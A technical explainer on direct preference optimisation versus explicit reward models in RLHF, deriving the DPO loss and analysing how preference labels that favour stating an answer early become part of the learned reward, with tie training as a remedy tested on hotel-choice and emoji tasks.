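# Direct preference optimisation and explicit reward models when preference labels reward a shortcut

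## The two methods and when they give the same answer

A language model usually learns first to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. After that, it often learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to fit a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, DPO produces the same model as RLHF.

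DPO needs much less computing power and memory than standard RLHF. It keeps two models in memory during training instead of four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Many well-known open models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, were trained with DPO or a variant of it, according to Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* in a textbook on RLHF.

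### One preference pair

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40, takes two hours and thirty-five minutes, and ends in a city whose clocks run an hour ahead. Someone asks a model when the train arrives. One response reads: "13:15 local time. The journey ends at 12:15 by the clocks where it began, and the destination is an hour ahead." The other reads: "The journey ends at 12:15 by the clocks where it began. The destination is an hour ahead, so the train arrives at 13:15 local time." A rater marks the response that opens with the answer as better.

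A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred (or chosen) and the other as rejected. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Both methods also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and penalise the policy for departing from it.

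The label doesn't record why the rater preferred the first response. The rater may dislike hunting for the answer, or the first response may just have looked more confident. Both responses contain the same facts and reach the same time, so if the developers wanted labels to measure whether a response is correct and well supported, this one measures something else. If many labels in the data favour the same answer position, that position becomes a shortcut, which is a feature that helps predict the labels in training but is not what the developers meant the labels to measure. Xiao and colleagues give response length and style as examples, and report that policies exploit such features under both RLHF and DPO.

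The shortcut in the train example is early prediction, which means committing to an answer at the start of a response, before the evidence or reasoning that should support it. This does little harm on a timetable question but can do a lot of harm on a hard one. A language model writes from left to right, so an answer in the first line cannot use reasoning the model has not yet written.

### Scoring responses, then training on the score

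RLHF in its two-stage form starts from an assumption about how raters choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons, gives every response a hidden number, its reward. The chance that a rater prefers one response to another then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

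Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, raters pick each response half the time. If one reward is higher by 1, raters pick that response about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Nobody observes $r^*$. In the first stage developers therefore train a network $r_\phi$ to make the labels they did collect as probable as possible, by minimising

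$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. This is ordinary logistic regression on a difference of scores. The network is usually a copy of the language model with one linear layer on top of its final hidden representation, which turns that representation into a single number. Such a network is an explicit reward model.

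In the second stage the policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could move to responses unlike those used to train the reward model, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring response. Because text consists of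 discrete tokens (words or fragments of words), developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, and they normally use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with the same objective and worked out its solution for an arbitrary reward $r$. Fix a prompt, and define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

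The second expression takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to one. Write out the KL term in the objective, collect everything under one logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

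The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

As a recipe for training this is not much use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

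Given a policy, one can read off the reward for which it is optimal, apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. And that term does not matter. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so when one substitutes the right-hand side for $r^*$, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability of a response. Then

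$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_1) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_2)\big)$$

The probability of a label is now a function of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, with no reward in sight. What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, with $\rho_\theta(y)$ as the corresponding ratio, and make the observed labels as probable as possible, exactly as for a reward model:

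$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is $\mathcal{L}_R$ with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Lambert remarks that people often miss that DPO is learning a reward model, because it looks like a way of training a policy without one. The language model is itself the optimal policy for this reward, so no second training stage is needed. Implicit and explicit rewards process a response differently, which matters later.

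The train question shows how much the formula can amplify a preference. If 73% of raters prefer the answer-first response, its reward is higher by 1, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of that response against the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 7 when beta is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1, their default. If the reference policy gave the two responses equal probability, then with beta at 0.1 the optimal policy would almost always produce the answer-first response rather than the other, even though only 73% of raters prefer it.

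Training moves towards that policy by following the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, scaled by a weight that depends on how the implicit reward currently scores the two. The weight is close to one when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward and close to zero when the chosen response does, so the model learns mostly from pairs it orders wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline without this weighting, the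 model's summaries broke down into one word repeated over and over.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update for the train pair favours the answer-first response as a whole. A single pair provides no way to distinguish the tokens that made the response correct from the position of "13:15" at the front.

### What the equivalence requires

The derivation shows that the two methods return the same policy, and that this policy is the best one for the true reward, if four conditions hold: the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward and policy classes can represent the optimum, the comparisons cover the responses, and the optimisation is exact.

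The Bradley–Terry condition requires odds to multiply, so if raters favour A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one, they must favour A over C by six to one. Pooled labels need not satisfy this, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that cycle. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the assumption is unreasonable when labels come from many raters, as they must at scale, but adopts it for most of its analysis, as nearly everyone does. A failure of the assumption does not by itself make the two methods give different answers. Both still minimise the same loss, and if they can express the same rewards, they reach the same best fit.

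As for representation, the class of reward models must contain $r^*$, or a version of it shifted by a constant for each prompt, and the class of policies must contain $\pi^*$. The shift doesn't matter because two rewards that differ only in this way imply the same label probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if beta is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each reward has exactly one shifted version that can be written as a log-ratio of policies, so using this form loses no generality.

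Their theorem, however, allows the policy to be any distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to a table with a separate entry for each prompt and response, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all of them. The paper also confirms that both methods reach the best attainable value when the reward and policy classes both contain the optimum. When the policy class does not, DPO can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, depending on how often each pair appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with a constructed example, which a later section discusses.

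Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF share the same set of optimal solutions, whatever the coverage and however few the pairs, provided that the reward and policy classes match, the policy class contains the solutions, and the optimisation is exact. Sufficient coverage narrows this set to one policy, so two training runs cannot reach different policies. Without it, many rewards can fit the labels equally well. For example, if raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the labels determine how far A is ahead of B and C ahead of D, but not the gap between A and C.

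In practice DPO seems to need more coverage than RLHF does. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof of this by Song and colleagues (2024), which depends on how each method keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy, so it penalises drift wherever it occurs. The DPO loss compares the two policies only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit drift on other responses.

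Exact optimisation is the condition that fails most visibly. Rafailov and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the true reward, because a sentiment classifier supplied it: a small model, GPT-2-large, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy. It did so even when PPO received the classifier's own scores in place of a learned reward. Both methods were pursuing the same objective, so PPO had simply not reached its optimum. A proof about where two procedures end up has limited force when one of them stops on the way. (Later comparisons have often favoured reinforcement learning, so the lesson here is about optimisation and not about which method wins.)

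Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF-optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The equivalence does not seem to need this condition. They accept in their appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation holds without it, and their proof that it is necessary counts each pair's label in only one direction. With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens without limit, but so does the loss of an explicit reward model. When raters split in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF-optimal policy, whichever response that policy makes more likely. Yang and colleagues are right, however, that if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the optimal policy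 can rank the pair correctly by implicit reward and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

The four conditions don't restrict what the reward is made of. In the derivation, the "true reward" is the reward that generates the labels. Suppose raters respond to the quality of an answer plus a fixed bonus for stating its prediction first. Their labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with quality plus bonus as $r^*$, so the guarantee applies in full. Both methods recover this sum and return the policy that is optimal for it, including the early predictions that the bonus rewards.

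Shi and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF learn the same reward and return the same policy when their reward models can express the same set of functions, even if that set excludes the reward behind the preference labels. This is because both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions. The same is true when the labels reflect a reward that the developers never wanted. If the two methods respond differently to a shortcut, the cause must therefore be a difference in what their reward models can express or learn, comparisons that don't determine a single answer, or training that stops short of the optimum.

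## How a shortcut in the labels becomes part of the reward

A bonus for early answers is easy to put into numbers. Take questions with one right answer, and responses that state an answer either early, before any working, or late, after it. Every preference pair sets a right response against a wrong one and an early response against a late one. Raters choose the right response in 80% of pairs and the early response in 90%, and whether the chosen response is right is independent of whether it is early. (These rates are invented. A later section turns to real preferences for early answers.)

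### Two weights and four responses

Only two kinds of pair fit this description. In 74% of pairs, the right response is also the early one, and it wins 72 times out of 74. In the other 26%, the early response is wrong and the late one is right, and the wrong response wins 18 times out of 26.

Let the reward be a sum of two parts, a weight $w_R$ that a response earns for being right and a weight $w_E$ that it earns for being early. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the difference between the two rewards, so

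$$w_R + w_E = \ln\frac{72}{2}, \qquad w_E - w_R = \ln\frac{18}{8}$$

and therefore $w_R = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $w_E = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Logistic regression on enough of these pairs returns exactly these weights for any reward model, explicit or implicit, that can express such a sum.

With beta at 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses the same probability, both methods end up here:

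| Response | Share of pairs it wins | Reward | Probability under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, early | 72% | 3.58 | 72% |
| Right, late | 8% | 1.39 | 8% |
| Wrong, early | 18% | 2.20 | 18% |
| Wrong, late | 2% | 0 | 2% |

A wrong early response has a higher reward than a right late one and is preferred with probability 9/13, or 0.69. The fit is correct, because the raters do choose this way.

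The usual check on a reward model, its ranking accuracy against the raters' labels, would not catch the problem either. Because the weight for early is larger than the weight for right, the fitted reward ranks the early response higher in every pair, which gives it an accuracy of 90%. A reward based only on correctness would score 80%, even though it would rank the right response higher in every pair and the fitted reward does so in only 74%.

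At a lower beta the policy looks better than the reward behind it. With beta at 0.1 the odds in the table rise to the tenth power, and the policy gives a right early response almost every time. The trouble comes with questions that the model cannot answer without working through them. If the only candidates are an early guess that is wrong and a late answer that is right, and the reference policy finds them equally likely, the trained policy favours the wrong one by about 3,300 to 1. (A reference policy that already leans towards some of the responses complicates the ranking, as a later section explains.)

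The example also assumes that the reward is a sum of two features. The pairs compare right-early responses with wrong-late ones, and right-late with wrong-early, but never link the two groups, so they fix all four rewards only under this assumption. If each response had its own free entry in a table, the gap between the groups would be undetermined, like the gap between A and C in the previous section, until raters judged a linking pair, such as right-early and right-late. Gradient descent on a free table reaches the same probabilities as above if it starts from the reference policy, because each step moves the two responses in a pair by equal and opposite amounts. A different starting point would give different probabilities that fit the labels equally well.

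### A formula for the shortcut's weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the same kind of weight for arbitrary features. They studied a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$$

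Here $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $\theta$ their weights. The paper calls a feature causal if it helps determine how good the response is, and spurious otherwise. It assumes that changing only the spurious features would not change human preferences.

For such a policy, the implicit reward is also a weighted sum of features, plus a term that cancels within a pair. DPO therefore reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses. A linear explicit reward model fits the same regression, with beta at 1 and the reference weights at zero, so the analysis covers both methods.

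Logistic regression generally has no closed-form solution. Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line near zero, an approximation that works while reward differences stay below about 1. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives a system of linear equations. With one quality feature $q$ and one shortcut $s$, its solution for the shortcut is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

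where $\theta_s$ is the change from the reference policy's weight. The means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ record by how much the chosen response exceeds the rejected one, on average, in quality and in the shortcut. The $\Sigma$ terms are average products of these differences, so $\Sigma_{qs}$ is positive when the better response in a pair also tends to have more of the shortcut.

The paper identifies two channels in the numerator. Mean bias, the term with $\mu_s$, arises when chosen responses have more of the shortcut than rejected ones. Correlation leakage, the term with $\Sigma_{qs}$, arises when the shortcut is correlated with quality. In the worked example, $\mu_q$ is 0.6, $\mu_s$ is 0.8, $\Sigma_{qs}$ is 0.48, and the other two terms equal 1. The formula gives 1.33 for early, and the matching formula gives 0.56 for right. These values are in the correct order but are too small, because the reward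 differences in this example reach 3.58. Moya and colleagues found the same underestimate in their simulations and could correct it by measuring how far the sigmoid had flattened.

The leakage term has a minus sign. When the better response tends to have the shortcut and also tends to win, the term subtracts from the shortcut's weight the part of the shortcut's success that quality already explains, as any regression does with correlated predictors. The name "leakage" is slightly misleading because it suggests that correlation with quality adds to the weight.

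### Labels that ignore the shortcut

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that if either channel is open, the shortcut "generically" receives a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data. They explain in an appendix that they say "generically" because the weight can still be zero, but only if the two terms cancel exactly. Such cases form a set of measure zero, so a case drawn at random would never be one of them.

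A small change to the example shows what this leaves out. Suppose raters care only about correctness and choose the right response in 80% of pairs, regardless of where the answer appears. In 90% of pairs, the right response is also the one that answers early. Chosen responses are then early 74% of the time, so $\mu_s$ is 0.48, and $\Sigma_{qs}$ is 0.8. But $\mu_q$ is 0.6, so the numerator, $0.48 - 0.8 \times 0.6$, is zero.

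If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward made only of the quality features, the weights that generated the labels, with zero on the shortcut, also minimise the expected loss. If the features are not perfectly collinear, no other weights do as well. Raters who ignore the shortcut therefore always produce the cancellation, even though it has measure zero among all conceivable combinations of means and correlations. The paper assumes such raters from the outset.

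The two situations can look alike in a summary of the data, since in both the early response usually wins:

| | Raters favour early answers | Early answers accompany right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is right | 80% | 80% |
| Chosen response is early | 90% | 74% |
| Pairs of a wrong early and a right late response | 26% | 10% |
| Wrong early response wins such a pair | 69% | 20% |
| Fitted weight for right | 1.39 | 1.39 |
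| Fitted weight for early | 2.20 | 0 |
| Early response wins against an equally right late one | 90% | 50% |

When the labels themselves favour the shortcut, more labels, longer training and a better model all bring the reward closer to one that favours early answers, so developers have to change the supervision. The same three measures can help remove the shortcut when it is only correlated with quality.

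### How an innocent correlation still gets in

Models do learn shortcuts that no rater favoured. One reason is that training stops before it reaches the optimum. At the start, DPO counts every pair equally, so the first steps raise each feature's weight in proportion to how much more of it the chosen responses have than the rejected ones. In the second version of the example, that difference is 0.48 for early and 0.6 for right. Under the linearised gradient, the weight for early rises to about 0.41 by the time the weight for right reaches 0.69. It then falls at about a ninth of the speed at which it rose, because only one pair in ten separates the two features.

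One of Moya and colleagues' simulations shows a similar pattern. Labels depended only on the quality features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. Over 15,000 steps, the shortcut weights overshot their predicted size, then drifted down but were still too large at the end. The authors attribute this to reward differences that had become too large for the linear approximation to hold, although a slow return to zero would look much the same.

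A second reason is that models measure quality imperfectly. Suppose the raters still care only about correctness, but the model's own check identifies the right response in just 75% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the answer's position. Picking the response with the early answer identifies it in 90%. Position therefore provides information about correctness that the check misses, and the best-fitting weights are 0.94 for an early answer and 0.32 for the check. The shortcut gets almost three times the weight of the real signal, although no rater rewarded it, and more data would not change this.

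For their follow-up study in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data in which a hidden quality score alone determined the labels. The model's quality features were noisy readings of that score. This seems closer to the situation of a language model, which can detect an answer's position more easily than its truth.

Sometimes no pair separates the shortcut from quality. In Moya and colleagues' demonstration for an explicit reward model, every pair that differed on one of the quality features differed by the same amount on the spurious feature. The labels then determine only the sum of the two features' weights, and gradient descent from zero makes those weights equal. This is the coverage problem from the previous section, and one pair that differed by unequal amounts on the two features would begin to solve it.

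### Why more data may not help

A learned shortcut does no harm while it keeps predicting quality. Moya and colleagues therefore compare a training distribution $P$ with a deployment distribution $Q$ in which the correlation is different. They measure success by $J_Q(\theta)$, the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to the labels in $Q$, and split the shortfall of a trained model $\hat\theta$ into two parts:

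$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \big[J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)\big] + \big[J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta_Q$ and $\theta_P$ are the best weights for deployment and for training. The second bracket is estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The first bracket does not contain the number of pairs, so more data from $P$ cannot reduce it. If quality behaves in the same way in both distributions, the change in the objective between training and deployment is approximately

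$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big)$$

A learned shortcut does harm only if it favours the right response less often in deployment than in training. In the first version of the example, the reward always ranks the early response first. If the early response is right in only 20% of deployment pairs, the reward ranks the right response first 20% of the time, however many labels it was trained on.

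The decomposition holds almost by definition, so the question is whether the first bracket is large in practice. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network to score items from a scrambled mixture of quality features and shortcuts. When they reversed the correlation at test time, the network ranked about 25% of pairs correctly by reward, and this figure stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The network was in effect an explicit reward model, because it had a scalar output and no reference policy.

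The design of that experiment explains much of the result. One shortcut input tracked quality with a coefficient of 6 and noise of 0.15, while the noise on the quality inputs was 1.0. The shortcut was therefore a much better measure of quality, and even a network with ample data and training would have used it. A log-linear simulation in the same paper is harder to explain. Its labels depended only on the quality features, yet accuracy under reversal levelled off just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. The authors capped the overall size of the weights, which tends to spread weight over correlated features, but this would not obviously have so large an effect.

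### Tie training

Moya and colleagues counter the shortcut by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut. They randomly label one response in each tie as chosen, then train on the ties and the ordinary pairs together with the same loss as before.

Random labels might seem to teach nothing. But suppose the model's reward favours the early response in a tie by 2.20. When the coin also favours the early response, the model was expecting that label, and the pair gets a weight of only 0.1 in the gradient. When the coin goes the other way, the weight is 0.9. On average the update pushes the difference towards zero. For a reward difference $m$, the average loss over both labels is

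$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Because the two responses have the same quality, the difference comes entirely from the shortcut, and so does the correction. Near zero it acts like a quadratic penalty on the shortcut weight alone.

The linearised theory also predicts the size of the effect. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of ordinary pairs in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the variance of the shortcut difference in ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ its variance in ties. Then

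$$\frac{\text{shortcut weight with ties}}{\text{shortcut weight without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

If 75% of pairs are ordinary and the other 25% are ties with five times the variance, the bound is $0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375$. The formula assumes that the variance is the same in every shortcut direction, and that the ties do not strengthen the pull towards the shortcut through its correlation with quality. In log-linear simulations with 8,000 pairs, the measured reduction followed the predicted curve. Ties with small differences in quality also worked, provided the differences in the shortcut were much larger.

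In the worked example with biased raters, the features are either present or absent, so ties cannot exaggerate the shortcut and the variance ratio is about 1. In the full logistic regression, 25% ties lower the weight for early from 2.20 to 1.21 and the weight for right from 1.39 to 1.13. A wrong early response now beats a right late one 52% of the time instead of 69%. The ties partly offset the raters' bias, but the weight for early cannot reach zero as long as the ordinary labels keep rewarding early answers.

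### The hotel experiment

To test the idea on a language model, Moya and colleagues generated descriptions of hotels and asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, which of two hotels suited a user better. Price, distance, star rating and certain amenities determined the correct choice. Seven other details, including the street number, building age and number of employees, did not affect it. In the training data, these details correlated almost perfectly with quality, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies.

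The authors trained the model with DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs. In a second run, they added ties until ties made up 30% of the data. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, one with the most attractive values for all seven details and the other with the least attractive.

| Test data | Ordinary pairs only | With 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Details follow quality, as in training | 92% | 92% |
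| Details unrelated to quality | 74% | 83% |
| Details run against quality | 64% | 87% |

Adding the ties did not reduce performance on familiar data and recovered most of the loss under reversal. The amount of data does not seem to explain this, because adding the same number of ties in which the better hotel also had the better details gave only 77% under reversal. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total gain.

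The labels in this experiment depended only on true quality, so this is a case in which a shortcut accompanies quality. DPO learned the shortcut within one pass over the data. The experiment did not test ties with raters who actively prefer the shortcut, and it included no explicit reward model. The tie-trained model did better when the details conflicted with quality than when they were random. A model that ignored the details should score about the same on all three tests, so the tie-trained model probably remained somewhat sensitive to them.

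### Choosing ties

Some ties change the model more than others. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, the average gradient from the tie is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues use this to get the same benefit from fewer ties. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. Then they train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the best candidates.

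One of the paper's scores estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, accounting for how the other weights would readjust. In log-linear models, these estimates were off by about 4% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. For a language model, the calculation takes a lot of computation, and measuring reliance requires a separate set of ties. The score that needs less computation is the absolute difference in implicit reward between the two responses, which requires only running the trained model and the reference model on the text. The paper proves that ranking ties by this score is the best option using reward differences alone, if shortcut differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data.

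The tests included a new hotel task, in which each response was the full profile of a recommended hotel. The results can't be compared with those of the first experiment because the format and the strength of the correlation differ. Accuracy is ranking accuracy by implicit reward, averaged over three runs with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last column gives the mean squared difference in implicit reward between two profiles that differ only in the irrelevant details.

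| Ties added to 5,000 pairs | Details unrelated to quality | Details run against quality | Squared reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 30.5% | 27.4 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 5.1 |
| 500 with the largest reward differences | 92.9% | 92.1% | 1.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 0.5 |

A well-chosen quarter of the pool worked almost as well as the whole pool. Another task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, in which the safe response was always preferred. The authors inserted blue diamond emojis into these pairs, usually putting more in the safe response. When the emoji pattern was reversed, 500 ties selected by reward difference reached 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. The score that takes less compute matched the more compute-intensive one on the hotel task and beat it on the emoji task. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct,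 gave a result in the same direction, with 62.6% against 27.2% on the reversed hotel task.

Ties reduced accuracy more on emojis. With the full pool, accuracy on data that resembled the training set fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected when a shortcut does help predict which response will win.

Training a new model also mattered. When the authors instead continued training the model that had already learned the shortcut, adding all 2,000 hotel ties raised accuracy on random details to 86.9%, but the squared reward difference also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed repaired, even though its reward remained at least as sensitive to the irrelevant details.

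### Finding true ties

In each of these experiments, the researchers either had written the formula for quality or could change the shortcut without changing anything else. Ordinary preference data has no formula for quality and no list of shortcuts. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes that a pool of ties is available, and does not establish how to build a reliable pool or how many ties to use.

If developers know the shortcut, they can edit it directly, as with the emojis. If they only suspect a few, such as length or formatting, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses to vary each one while preserving the content. For unknown shortcuts, they propose building ties across prompts. RRM, an existing method of this kind, pairs two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. However, such responses usually differ in content as well as style, and Moya and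 colleagues note that their theory does not cover ties that also act on the quality weights.

Asking raters to mark ties does not correct the shortcut, because the shortcut also affects which responses they call equal. Raters who give a bonus for early answers will mark a tie when the response with the later answer is better by exactly the amount of the bonus. A reward that has learned the raters' preferences already scores these two responses equally, so training on the pair does not change it. To correct the reward, tie labels have to come from a person or procedure that the shortcut does not influence.

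For early answers, a program could produce many edited pairs by moving the final answer to the front. Like the two responses about the train in the previous section, each pair would contain the same facts in a different order, so the responses would be ties if judged as finished texts. But a model that writes the answer first cannot use the working that follows, so developers may want the reward to favour working first. For that, they need labels that favour it too, because ties would train the reward to give no weight to where the answer appears. Such a reward would also leave the reference policy's balance of early and late answers unchanged. If the starting model produces nine early answers for every late one of the same quality, a policy trained on that reward will do the same.

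## What explicit and implicit reward models read in a response

The worked example in the previous section described each response by two features, right and early, which both methods could weigh equally well. A real network has to extract such features from text. Explicit and implicit reward models do this differently, even when they have the same training pairs, loss and starting language model.

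A language model converts the text up to each position into a vector, the hidden representation. To predict the next token, it multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. In an explicit reward model, a single trained vector $u$ replaces this matrix and multiplies the hidden representation $h(x,y)$ at the end of the response:

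$$r_{\mathrm{ex}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

The implicit reward keeps the matrix and adds up a contribution from every token:

$$r_{\mathrm{im}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. For the answer-first response to the train question, the explicit score comes from one vector computed after the last word. The implicit score depends on how much more likely training has made "13:15" as an opening, then "local" after it, and so on to the end. The term for each token uses the hidden representation from before that token, and the token itself affects the term only through its row of the unembedding matrix.

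### A gap in ranking accuracy

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the choice between explicit and implicit reward models matters most on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets, starting from three instruction-tuned models with two to seven billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On held-out pairs the two kinds were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52.4% of comparisons. On the other datasets it was ahead in 95.2%. The differences were consistent but not large, with the implicit reward losing 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

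The gap also affected training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the labels. Before this, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Afterwards it won 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

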